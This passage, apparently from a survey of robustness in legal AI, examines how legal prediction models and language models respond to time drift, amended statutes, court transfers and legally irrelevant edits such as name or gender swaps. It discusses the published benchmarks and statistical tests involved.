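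IRM's success there is weak evidence that it removed shortcuts. Chalkidis and Søgaard think the main problem was that ordinary training led the model to ignore rare topics, not that it learned spurious correlations. Changing the model's design so that it could focus on different words for each topic raised macro-F1 on EUR-LEX from 40.7 to 49.0 with ordinary training, which was more than half of IRM's gain. GroupDRO scored below ordinary training because rare topics seldom appeared in a training batch, so their weights shrank almost to zero.

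### Ukrainian courts before and during the invasion

The changes in the ECtHR and legislation datasets were mostly gradual. Ovcharov studied a more abrupt change, using about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). The models read the facts section and predicted whether the court granted the claim in full, in part or not at all. The table shows macro-F1 for the base version of XLM-R, a general multilingual model.

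| Training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The pre-war model scored 20.3 points lower on decisions from the invasion period than on pre-war ones. Part of the loss arises because the later decisions are harder to classify. Even a model trained on decisions from 2022–2026 scored 60.3 on them, 6.9 points below the pre-war model's score on its own period. The other 13.4 points come from the mismatched training data. The larger version of XLM-R lost 27.2 points, 9.1 because the later decisions are harder and 18.1 from training on pre-war decisions.

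These figures are approximate, because the paper reports two different sets of scores for models tested on their own period. In the other set, the base model scored 64.4 on pre-war decisions, which would reduce its loss to 17.5 points.

Models trained on recent decisions did well on old ones. The base model trained on 2022–2026 decisions scored 69.3 on pre-war decisions, slightly better than the model trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov's explanation is that new law mostly adds to old law without replacing it, so recent decisions refer to both, while pre-war decisions contain nothing about martial law. Consistent with this, the pre-war model's F1 fell most (21.8 points) for dismissed claims, and martial law had created new grounds for dismissal. Ovcharov also mentions new crimes such as collaboration with the enemy, but these should matter little in a dataset of civil and commercial cases.

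Changes in drafting could also explain some of the loss. The models process only the start of each text, so a change in how the courts opened the facts section, perhaps after the judicial reform of 2017, would have exposed them to unfamiliar wording. The study doesn't test this by editing the texts.

A simple classifier based on word counts scored much higher than XLM-R on pre-war decisions (86.5), but it also lost 27.9 points between the first period and the last. Holzinger and Colletti found a similar pattern in school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, where the models that relied on localised, highly distinctive features were the most accurate on data from the training period and lost accuracy fastest afterwards. It is therefore plausible that the word-count classifier relied on terms tied to a particular period. Such terms are not necessarily spurious. The name of a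 procedure that a reform later abolished, for example, could have been legally relevant while the procedure existed.

A small loss isn't always a good sign. Versions of XLM-R trained further on legal texts lost only 11 to 12 points, because they started from a lower score. In their base versions, the pre-war legal model scored 37.9 on decisions from the invasion, and the general model scored 46.9.

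Retraining the general models in chronological order raised their scores on decisions from the invasion by 16.5 to 19.0 points without reducing their performance on pre-war decisions. Training them in reverse order lowered their scores on those recent decisions by 12.2 to 14.3 points. But the chronological training included cases from the invasion, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had learned features that would still work after the next upheaval.

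### Amended statutes

In the Ukrainian data, the law, the cases and the way courts wrote about them all changed. An amended statute allows a more precise test, because a lawyer can work out which predictions should change. In *LawShift*, Han and colleagues tested five models this way on revisions of criminal statutes.

Han and colleagues divide an article of law into six parts:

1. the subject, or who can commit the offence
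2. the action
3. the object, or whom or what the action affects
4. objective conditions, such as the amount of money involved
5. subjective conditions, such as intent
6. the sentence

Each revision changes one or more of these parts. A newly revised statute often has no decided cases to supply a correct answer, so the researchers used metamorphic testing, which specifies how the predictions before and after a change should relate. A model passes if its prediction for the edited facts fits that relationship.

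For example, if a law against burgling houses is amended to cover caravans, the prediction for a caravan burglary should change from "not an offence under this article" to "offence", and the prediction for a house burglary should stay the same.

The models were reliable when the prediction should have stayed the same and did much worse when it should have changed. A model that ignored the amendment would produce this pattern, passing every test of the first kind and failing every test of the second. A pass rate averaged over both kinds would therefore mainly reflect how many of each the benchmark contained. Large language models adapted better than the other models only when the revision changed the sentence.

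All the models also did better when the relevant change was stated explicitly than when it was paraphrased. In the caravan example, a model might detect the new rule if the facts mention a "caravan" but miss it if they describe "the trailer in which the family slept". Han and colleagues infer that the models may be matching keywords instead of understanding what the law covers.

Matching keywords is a different fault from relying on paragraph numbers. The word "caravan" is legally relevant because it is evidence that the amended article applies. A model that depends on the exact word has learned a relevant feature too narrowly. It would fail when a witness used another word, but that failure wouldn't show that it relied on a spurious feature.

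*TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes the cause differently, summarising *LawShift* as showing that models fall back on outdated legal concepts from their training data. That is plausible for a language model trained on many judgments applying the old statute. A simpler explanation for a classifier that receives only the facts is that its input contains no information about the change in the law. Its developers would have to retrain it or give it the text of the statute.

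Few benchmarks can detect this kind of failure. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) points out that widely used datasets, including those in the LegalBench collection, assume that the applicable law is given and still valid. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) makes the same criticism of most general legal benchmarks, which test whether a model applies a rule correctly but not whether it can tell if the rule is still in force.

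*NitiBench+* audited 53 benchmarks. In 44 of them the correct answers cite statutes, but only nine record which version of the statute the answer relies on, and none grades a model on choosing the right version. The paper also compared the statutes cited in Thai court decisions with the text in force on 1 September 2026, and found that most decisions cite law that has since changed. A model that learns from those decisions therefore learns a good deal of outdated law, even if it takes no shortcuts.

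### Other courts, regions and articles

Moving a model to another court changes the law, the caseload and the drafting style all at once. The question the model has to answer may also change, as it did in an experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on opinions from the US Courts of Appeals, then tested it on the Supreme Court. Its accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 82.4% for the model they fine-tuned on both courts.

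Most of that gap can't count as evidence of a shortcut. The two sets of tasks come from different databases and only partly overlap, so the first model was tested on many questions it had never trained on. The first model also started from a slightly older version of Llama and trained for one pass through the data instead of three.

Accuracy on Supreme Court tasks rose by as much as 18.8 points in the first fifth of training, then declined and levelled off at 11.3 points above the starting level. Accuracy on Courts of Appeals tasks rose throughout. At first, the model may have learned things that are useful for both courts, such as how to find the outcome in a long opinion. Later it seems to have learned things that helped only with the Courts of Appeals, which could include drafting habits as well as the answer codes and definitions specific to the Courts of Appeals database. Testing the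 model on a question that both courts' databases define in the same way would help separate these possibilities.

Ovcharov tested transfer between countries by fine-tuning the base version of XLM-R first on Swiss cases and then on pre-war Ukrainian ones. The Swiss cases came from *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), a dataset of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2020 in German, French and Italian. Training on them raised the model's scores on Ukrainian decisions by 3 to 10 points, but its score still fell by 21.3 points between the pre-war period and the invasion, compared with 20.3 points without the Swiss training.

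Ovcharov concludes that drift over time is intrinsic to legal language rather than specific to one jurisdiction, but the experiment measured drift only in Ukraine, so it doesn't support such a broad claim. We wouldn't expect Swiss judgments to prepare a model for Ukrainian martial law, since they contain nothing about it. The result does suggest that exposure to a second legal system didn't make the model rely on features that last longer.

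Comparisons within one country are better for finding shortcuts, because much of the law stays the same. Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis used the Swiss dataset to study transfer between regions and between areas of law. Models trained on all the groups generally did better than models trained on a single group, including on the groups with the lowest scores. Varied training data may have helped by making local habits less useful for prediction, but the models trained on all the groups also had more cases to learn from.

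FairLex is a benchmark that covers the ECtHR and courts in the United States, Switzerland and China. It compares a model's performance across groups defined by attributes such as region, language, gender and area of law. FairLex found disparities in many of these comparisons, and methods such as GroupDRO and IRM did not reduce them consistently. Researchers can use a lower score for one region to decide where to look for a shortcut, but the score alone doesn't show that the model uses one.

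Cases from the European Court of Human Rights let researchers change the legal question while keeping the court the same. In a 2023 study, Santosh and colleagues tested a model on Convention articles missing from its training data. The model did better when it was given the article's text along with the facts than when it was given the facts alone. The researchers also treated each article as a separate domain and trained the model to make its internal features more alike across articles, which improved its predictions for articles it hadn't seen.

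Drafting habits stay largely the same in that test, because the same registry writes the facts whichever article is at issue. A model could therefore do well on an unseen article by recognising cues that indicate a violation of any article. Good transfer to new articles is evidence against shortcuts based on a case's topic, but not against shortcuts based on the court's template.

### Risk scores for younger birth cohorts

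Some tools used in criminal courts work from a short list of facts about a person, such as age and previous arrests, rather than from judgments. They estimate the risk that the person will be arrested. Montana, Nagin, Neil and Sampson reported in 2023 that models trained on people from older birth cohorts consistently overestimated the risk of arrest for people born later. The bias appeared with different kinds of models and different sets of risk factors, and in every racial group the researchers examined.

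Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of every 100 people born in 1980 who had a certain record at 17 were arrested by the age of 24, but only 20 of every 100 people born in 1995 with the same record were. A tool that learned from the older group would predict that 40 of every 100 people in the younger group would be arrested, twice the true number. This is concept shift, because the same record now goes with a different probability of arrest.

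The mistake here is to assume that a previous arrest indicates the same level of risk in every generation. It is genuinely predictive in both groups, and courts may be allowed to consider it. The cause can't be a drafting artefact, such as a stock phrase or paragraph number that could be deleted, because the tool doesn't read text that a court wrote after the event.

Halving every score would correct them only if the risk had fallen by the same proportion for everyone. If it had fallen by half for people with one earlier arrest and by a tenth for people with five, halving the scores would make the second group look much safer than they were. Developers would need recent outcomes for people with each kind of record, and those take years to collect. A tool that predicts arrests up to the age of 24 can't be fully checked on today's 17-year-olds for another seven years.

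Even then, the outcomes would show how often the police arrested people, not how often people broke the law. Arrests can fall because fewer people commit crimes or because the police stop making arrests for minor offences. The old scores would be too high in both cases, but the younger group's behaviour would have changed only in the first.

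## Tests that change one thing in a case

Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature by editing it in a case and comparing the model's predictions for the two versions.

### Invariance and sensitivity

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which adapted this approach from software testing, describes two kinds of test that edit an input. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the prediction. A sensitivity test, which the paper calls a directional expectation test, makes an edit that should change the prediction in a specified way.

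Let x be a case, τ(x) its edited version and f the model. An invariance test requires f(τ(x)) = f(x). A sensitivity test requires f(τ(x)) = y_τ, where y_τ is the correct outcome of the edited case. Checking only that the prediction changed would be too lenient, because if the edit turned a theft into a loan, a model that switched from "theft" to "arson" would pass.

Researchers need both tests because a model that gives every case the same answer passes every invariance test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that its measures of invariance and sensitivity place no bound on each other, so a high score on one implies nothing about the other. The paper is about language models that grade other models' answers, where researchers adopted invariance tests but not sensitivity tests.

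### A theft case with four edits

Suppose a statute defines theft as taking another person's property without consent, intending to keep it. The model has to say whether this invented case is theft: "Daniel Price took Maria Lopez's bicycle from outside a library without her permission. He intended to keep it." The correct answer is yes.

| What changes | Edit | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's name | "Daniel Price" becomes "Samuel Okafor" | Still theft |
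| Stock phrase | The text now begins "The facts may be summarised as follows" | Still theft |
| Wording | "Without asking Maria Lopez, Daniel Price removed her bicycle from outside a library, planning to keep it." | Still theft |
| Intent to keep the goods | The last sentence becomes "He intended to return it that evening" | Not theft |

A model that always answers "theft" fails only the last edit, while one that searches for the words "intended to keep" fails only the paraphrase. Both pass three of the four edits, so they have the same average pass rate despite making different errors. Researchers should report results for each edit separately, or count a case as passed only if the model is right about every version.

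The last edit replaces Price's intention instead of deleting the sentence that states it. If the sentence were deleted, judges might disagree about whether taking the bicycle is enough to show that Price meant to keep it, so the test would have no clear correct answer. The question also has to name the charge, because borrowing a bicycle without permission may be a different offence.

Building such a test on real cases takes six steps:

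1. Choose a feature and write down the legal rule that makes it irrelevant or decisive.
2. Select the cases. For a sensitivity test, start with cases that the model gets right. If it already answers "not theft", the same answer after the edit doesn't show that it noticed the change in intention.
3. Make the edit and any changes that it requires elsewhere, such as new pronouns.
4. Ask a lawyer who hasn't seen the predictions to decide the correct outcome of each version.
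5. Run both versions with the same prompt and settings. Record the probability of each answer if the model provides it.
6. Repeat the test with a control edit that changes about as much text but should have no effect.

### A benchmark with both kinds of edit

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, designed a set of tests for Chinese criminal law that combines both kinds. It has four families of change:

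- Fairness edits change attributes of the people or the procedure, such as the defendant's gender or the level of the court.
- Robustness edits reword the facts, or change their legal meaning, for example from intentional to negligent conduct.
- Adversarial framing adds text that pushes the model towards a conclusion, such as an invented legal authority.
- Statute confusion tests whether the model can choose between similar offences, such as theft and fraud.

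The researchers used templates for bribery, drug offences and other crimes to build 8,000 pairs of short cases for testing edits that should change the prediction. Each pair comes with a list of the edits and the articles of law that apply before and after. The legal validity of the pairs therefore depends on the templates and the rules behind them. The paper doesn't describe a review by lawyers like the one for the CAIL-MC pairs.

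Some pairs also change more than one thing. In the paper's example, the edit adds an intermediary, a benefit and the defendant's surrender to the police to a bribery case, and the recorded effect is that the article on surrender now applies. A model could pass by detecting only the surrender. Combined edits may also explain why the applicable articles change in 42% of the cases labelled as changes of expression and 55% of those labelled as noise, although neither kind of edit should change them by itself.

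The researchers tested GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt, with a prompt that sets out steps of legal reasoning, and with worked examples. They compared the results with those of their own system, LexGuard, which also uses GPT-5.2. In LexGuard, one copy of the language model acts as prosecutor and another as defence lawyer, and both extract facts and propose articles. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then works out which articles the facts satisfy. The conditions don't mention irrelevant attributes such as wealth, so these attributes can't affect the solver directly, but they can still affect which facts the language model extracts.

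The table shows the main results as percentages. A prediction counts as right only if the model names exactly the correct set of articles.

| Method | Right after an edit that should matter | Same prediction after adversarial text | Right before and after adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.1 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning steps | 70.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples | 73.6 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
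| LexGuard | 77.0 | 26.0 | 15.7 |

GPT-5.2 appears to handle relevant changes far better than irrelevant ones, but the columns come from different cases. The templates produce short texts with an average of 1.65 applicable articles. The researchers added the adversarial text to longer cases from two existing collections, which average about five articles, and they count a prediction as changed if any article in it changes. We can calculate from the published rates that GPT-5.2 named exactly the right set of articles in about 2% of those cases before the researchers added anything. The paper doesn't report how often predictions change when the model reads the same case again.

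LexGuard's reported results with adversarial text contradict each other. According to the table, it was right both before and after the text was added in 15.7% of cases. But in a breakdown by collection and type of text, its accuracy after the addition was no more than 5.7% in any group. The two figures can't both describe the same cases, so the size of LexGuard's advantage is uncertain.

On statute confusion, LexGuard chose exactly the right articles in 88.7% of the cases where one of the similar offences applied, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2. The paper doesn't separately report whether results stay the same when names, gender or wording change. Its evidence on changes that shouldn't matter comes from adversarial text, which tests resistance to manipulation more than sensitivity to drafting artefacts.

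### Masking single words

An older set of invariance tests comes from *Knowledge is Power*, whose masking experiments covered Legal-BERT and other classifiers. The researchers used eight edits. Six replaced one function word, one word of any kind, one punctuation mark, one auxiliary verb, one article or one preposition with a placeholder. Another removed the number in front of the description of the facts, and the last removed the dot after that number.

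Legal experts advised on the edits. They thought some would never change the judgment and others would not change it in most circumstances. The researchers did not mask the prepositions "of" and "for", which can express ownership or purpose.

The size of the effect is unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures. According to its text, irrelevant changes altered at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's predictions, especially predictions of which articles the ECtHR had found violated. But in the table for that task, each type of edit changed only 0.17–0.34% of predictions.

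The two figures could measure different things. The table may count every edited text separately, while the 14.40% may be the share of cases in which at least one of many possible edits changed the prediction. If each edit independently had a 0.22% chance of doing so, about 70 edits per case would change the prediction in 14.4% of cases. But the paper doesn't describe such a count, and the 14.40% could be left over from an earlier experiment.

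The 2024 version, *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, gives the figure as "at most 11.27%" instead. That number matches the result for masking any single word in LEDGAR, which contains contract clauses and no court decisions. The researchers point out that this masking can hide the word that identifies the topic, so the figure doesn't measure reliance on irrelevant words. The two versions also report different results for BigBird, a model for long texts. Masking one word changed 16.65% of its predictions of ECtHR violations in the earlier version and 3.9% in the later one. Until someone resolves these differences, we can't tell from the experiments how often irrelevant words change predictions about court decisions.

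Even a correct figure of 0.2% would not show that Legal-BERT does not rely on drafting artefacts, because the numbering edit removes only the number in front of the description. If a cue appears 30 times in a text, removing one instance leaves 29 for the model to use. When T.Y.S.S and colleagues deleted all the paragraph numbers in the older dataset, macro-F1 collapsed.

### Restricting the model's attention

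The remedy in both versions changes how the model combines words. BERT models use attention, which gives each pair of words a score that determines how much one word influences the model's representation of the other. The researchers first ran a tool that extracts subjects, verbs and objects from the text, then discarded repetition and linked the remaining words in a graph. They set Aᵢⱼ to 1 if the graph connects words i and j, and to 0 otherwise. If S is the matrix of ordinary attention scores, the new scores are

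S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A)

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and α lies between 0 and 1. Connected pairs keep their score, and the scores of all other pairs shrink to α times their original value.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a word has a score of 2 with each of two other words, but the graph connects it to only one of them. The formula halves the unconnected word's score to 1. After the model converts the scores into shares, the connected word receives 73% of the attention and the unconnected word receives 27%, instead of half each. But if both scores were −2, halving would raise the unconnected word's score to −1, and that word would receive the 73%. The formula therefore doesn't always reduce the influence of the words it is supposed to suppress.

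Grammar is also a poor guide to legal relevance. A sentence such as "The applicant was represented by Mr Smith" has a clear subject and verb, so the graph would probably keep "represented", the best-known spurious word in the ECtHR data. Compared with Legal-BERT, the remedy raised macro-F1 from 66.0 to 68.5 on ECtHR violations and from 81.9 to 83.5 on LEDGAR. These scores come from ordinary held-out data, where dropping a shortcut may not help.

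### Paraphrases as a baseline

A model that changes 12% of its answers after a name swap may be responding to the names, or it may change that many answers after any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.272).

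A version with 70 billion parameters was more stable, but the gap between the gender swap (7.4%) and the paraphrase (6.0%) was larger (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence of an effect specific to gender, because correcting for testing two models would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. A more sensitive comparison of the answer probabilities gave p = 0.016. The paraphrase baseline therefore doesn't account for every effect of gender.

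The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit being tested. In a separate experiment on medical triage, Yang and colleagues increased the share of the text they paraphrased from 5% to 60%, and the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on one question. Comparing a one-word name swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless.

Running the unchanged case several times is a useful check on random variation, but it isn't enough, because rewording a case can also change the output. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier medical study, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline. The reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have altered the medical meaning, which would raise the baseline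 and hide real effects.

Counting changed answers misses smaller movements. If the probability of "guilty" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same. The researchers therefore also measured the distance d between the answer probabilities before and after each edit, and calculated for every case i

Δᵢ = d(original, target edit) − d(original, paraphrase)

An average Δ clearly above zero means that the target edit has more effect than rewording. This method revealed a gender bias when models decided whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The method needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial developers don't provide.

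A verdict shouldn't depend on the defendant's name or on how an equivalent description is worded. A model that changes 14% of its answers after either edit therefore fails both invariance tests, even though its rate for names matches the rewording baseline. The baseline helps researchers decide whether the problem is specific to names or a general instability, which may need a different remedy.

### A name swap in 500 cases

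Suppose a researcher has 500 criminal cases. Swapping the defendant's name changes the prediction in 60 of them (12%), and a paraphrase of similar size changes it in 55 (11%). If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.11 × 0.89/500) = 0.020

or about two percentage points. The gap of one point is only half its standard error, so the experiment shows no specific effect of the name. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5 points, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect either.

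The samples aren't independent, however, because both edits start from the same 500 cases. A case near the borderline may change under either edit, and such cases contribute nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of cases that only the name swap changes, and c the number that only the paraphrase changes. The standard error is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

with n = 500. The gap is always (b − c)/n, or one point, but its standard error depends on how many cases change under both edits. The p-values below come from an exact two-sided test of whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce.

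| Changed by both edits | Only by the name (b) | Only by the paraphrase (c) | Standard error in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 55 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

Pairing can make the estimate much more precise, so researchers should keep the result for each case, not just the totals. In this example, though, no amount of overlap brings the p-value below 0.05.

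The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose the new names come from an ethnic minority, and 50 of the 60 changes are from "not guilty" to "guilty", while the paraphrase's 55 changes split 28 to 27 between the two directions. The name swap then adds a net 40 guilty predictions, and the paraphrase adds at most one. Comparing only the totals would hide this strong evidence of bias.

### Edits that change the legal meaning

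An invariance test is valid only if the edit is legally irrelevant. Giving Daniel Price the surname Lopez might suggest that he is related to the bicycle's owner, and some legal systems have special rules for theft within a family. A paraphrase that replaces "took" with "stole" states the legal conclusion. One that replaces "intended to keep it" with "kept it" omits his intention at the time of the taking. Masking words at random will sometimes hide a "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

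Even a careful name swap changes other things too. The new name may be rarer, or the model may split it into more pieces. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, because the researcher can't change an attribute without also changing the words that express it. Using many names for each group reduces the chance that one unusual name causes the result.

Lawyers can review the edits to catch changes in legal meaning, but they may disagree about borderline ones. Researchers can drop the pairs on which the reviewers disagree, but then they test the model mainly on easy distinctions. They should report how many pairs they dropped and why.

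Masking can also make text unnatural, because a placeholder in the middle of a sentence looks unlike anything in a court's files. Masking tests therefore need a control too, such as masking an equally common word elsewhere. Template cases avoid broken sentences but may be too simple. Those in *Which Changes Matter?* average 135 Chinese characters, while the cases in one of the study's real collections average 889. A model that detects a changed intention in a short case may miss it in a longer one.

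In sensitivity tests, researchers can guard against artificial cues, like those suspected in the rewritten Chinese cases, by editing in both directions. If they turn some thefts into innocent borrowing and some real cases of borrowing into thefts, traces of editing appear with both outcomes and no longer indicate the answer.

### Cues that nobody thought to test

A model can pass tests for every cue on a list and still rely on one that isn't listed. To find other possible cues, T.Y.S.S and colleagues recommend using word-based models, like their decision trees, and a predictor that uses only the length of the text. If length alone predicts the outcome well, researchers should test whether adding or removing irrelevant background changes the answers of the model being tested. The team also recommends comparing any new model with a simple classifier built to exploit the known cues, to show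 how much of the new model's score those cues could explain.

When a prompted model's training data isn't available, researchers can instead train the simple classifier to predict the model's own answers. If the word "summarised" helps to predict when a language model will answer "guilty", it is worth testing the word by deleting it from some cases and adding it to others. A classifier based on single words would miss a cue that depends on position, such as a stock sentence that matters only when it opens the text.

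Even for a cue on the list, finding no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores it. If an edit changes no predictions in 500 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to the kind of cases in the sample. A stock phrase that has no effect in clear thefts could still change the prediction in a case where the evidence of intent is evenly balanced.

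## How large language models respond to legally irrelevant facts

Researchers usually can't search a prompted model's training data for suspicious features, so they can study only its answers. Suppose a model proposes longer prison terms when a higher court hears the case. It may have learned this from judgments, because higher courts hear more serious cases, or from news reports, or from the feedback its developers used to train it. A researcher can show that the court level affects the sentence by changing the court's name, but this test can't show where the model learned the pattern.

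A model's training data may also include the test cases, a problem called contamination. Contamination inflates accuracy and can hide bias in tests that edit the facts of a case. If a model has memorised a published judgment with a 36-month sentence, it may repeat 36 months whether the edited text describes a man or a woman, even if it would give them different sentences in a new case.

One experiment in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* may show the effects of contamination. The researchers took legal questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and removed everything except the four answer options. Averaged over three legal subjects, Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the right option 65.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 120B 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. With the questions included, they scored 87.3% and 77.6%. The researchers conclude that the models exploit patterns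 in the options. Such patterns would be spurious features, since an option's style has no bearing on whether it is legally correct. But MMLU has been public for years, so the models may have memorised the questions and recognised them from their options. Some options may also be recognisable as false statements of law even without the question.

A model may also change its answer because of noise, which a paraphrase baseline helps to rule out, or because it is deferring to the user. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of Korean court tasks, includes a version of a question that first suggests the lower court's ruling was more persuasive. A model that changes its answer in response is following the user's opinion and hasn't necessarily linked any feature of the case to an outcome.

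### Personal and procedural details in Chinese sentencing

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested whether 16 language models changed the sentences they gave defendants in response to 65 attributes that should make no difference. These include personal attributes, such as the defendant's ethnicity or the judge's age, and procedural ones, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and replaced the wording that mentioned each attribute with versions that gave other values. They excluded cases where the law makes an attribute relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Their total of 177,100 case descriptions equals 1,100 judgments multiplied by 161 attribute values, so many of the descriptions are versions of the same case.

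They used three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the model's answer changes when the attribute changes.
- Bias is a consistent shift in one direction, such as longer sentences for men.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

A model can be biased without imbalanced inaccuracy, which means larger errors for one group than for another. In an example from the paper, the real sentence is 150 months for both sexes, and the model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The predictions differ by 100 months, but the error is 50 months for each sex.

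To measure bias, Hu and colleagues fitted a regression for each attribute:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × attribute + judgment effect + ε

The judgment effect accounts for everything the versions of one case have in common, so α measures only the difference the attribute makes. An α of 0.05 would mean a sentence about 5% longer, or roughly two extra months on a 36-month term.

Hu and colleagues found inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy across the models. The biases were stronger for demographic attributes than for others, and slightly stronger for procedural facts than for facts about the offence and the parties. Because the biases had a consistent direction, they are good evidence that the models relied on the attributes and were not just unstable.

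The 161 values give 96 comparisons per model, or 1,536 for all 16 models, so about 77 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance even if no attribute had any effect. Hu and colleagues therefore also assessed the overall pattern across attributes and models. It is also debatable whether some of the attributes are legally irrelevant. The level of the court, for example, doesn't make an offence worse, but it is evidence that the authorities considered the case serious.

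More accurate models tended to be more biased, perhaps because they reproduced unequal treatment by Chinese courts. More inconsistent models tended to be less biased, so a low inconsistency score does not guarantee fairness. Sixteen models are too few to establish why these patterns arise.

### Gender in Korean and Czech cases

*TriBench-Ko* tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, which was near the frontier when the benchmark appeared in May 2026. The models judged whether a statement, such as a summary of a ruling, was correct. They did not decide cases. In the items on demographic bias, the researchers changed a person's gender, nationality or socioeconomic status and kept the legally relevant facts the same. GPT-5.4 scored 0.65 for gender, 0.90 for nationality and 1.00 for socioeconomic status.

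The samples seem too small to confirm that the problem is specific to gender, as it appears to be. The gender scores of the four best models are all multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 judgments each. With that sample size, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's gender score would run from about 0.43 to 0.82. The nationality scores fit a sample of ten, which would give an interval of about 0.60 to 0.98. The items with a gender swap may also have been harder.

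The paper's overall figures allow a better test. GPT-5.4 was right about 85.2% of all the versions in the demographic items, and about both versions of a pair 80.8% of the time, so it was right about only one version in 2 × (85.2 − 80.8) = 8.8% of pairs. When it received an identical prompt several times, its answers agreed 99.5% of the time. The demographic edits thus seem to have changed more answers than rerunning the model would. But the repeated prompts concerned other items, and an ordinary paraphrase might have changed just as many answers. The scores are evidence that answers are unstable after demographic edits, but they aren't evidence of bias for or against women, because they record only whether an answer was correct and not whom it favoured.

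A Czech study is better suited to finding the direction of an effect. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) described one divorcing couple to four models and asked how the parents should divide the care of their children. They called the parents Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers then gave one parent a problem, such as heavy drinking, and ran each combination 20 times. The neutral labels matter because Eve had taken parental leave and earned less than Adam, so a model might treat the two differently for reasons other than gender.

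The table shows the average percentage of care that GPT-5 nano gave to the parent with the problem. Parent1 has Adam's circumstances and Parent2 has Eve's.

| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards the other parent | 1.9 | 22.2 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Violence towards the children | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Heavy drinking | 28.2 | 32.4 | 19.4 | 28.4 |
| Restricting the children's contacts | 40.3 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 43.5 |

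Eve received a larger share than Adam for at least eight of the nine problems. With neutral labels, Parent2 received the larger share for only five of those eight. The gap was widest for violence towards the other parent, where a violent Eve received 20 points more than a violent Adam. With about 18 usable answers for each, the standard error of that gap is roughly 8 points. This gap reversed when the researchers removed the names, which suggests that the names mattered.

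But errors in the recorded answers could explain part of it. For violence towards the children, Eve's average was 5.50 with a standard deviation of 22.35. One answer of 100%, one of 10% and eighteen of 0% would produce exactly these figures. The model is unlikely to have given sole care to a mother who repeatedly hurt her children, so the 100% answer may have the parents' shares reversed. A few similar reversals could account for much of the 20-point gap, since Eve's answers there also varied widely (standard deviation 33.9, compared with 7.1 for Adam).

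Harašta and colleagues present their results as exploratory. Depending on the model, 9% to 20% of answers were unusable, and all four models (GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) were weaker than the best available at the time. Twenty runs of one scenario show how much a model's answers vary for this couple, but don't show how it would treat other families.

### Irrelevant facts in bankruptcy cases

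US bankruptcy law lets people keep some of their property, up to limits such as $4,450 for a vehicle. For *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates bankruptcy cases and calculates the right answers from the statutes. A model can't have memorised the cases, because they are new, and it doesn't need to recall the law, because the statutes are in the prompt.

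The researchers added irrelevant facts, unfounded opinions about which property the law protects, or both. In one case, a couple has moved from Arizona to Wisconsin. One of them returns to Arizona for 28 days to take a boating course, which doesn't change where they live. The debtor's name is also on a savings account that holds a nephew's money.

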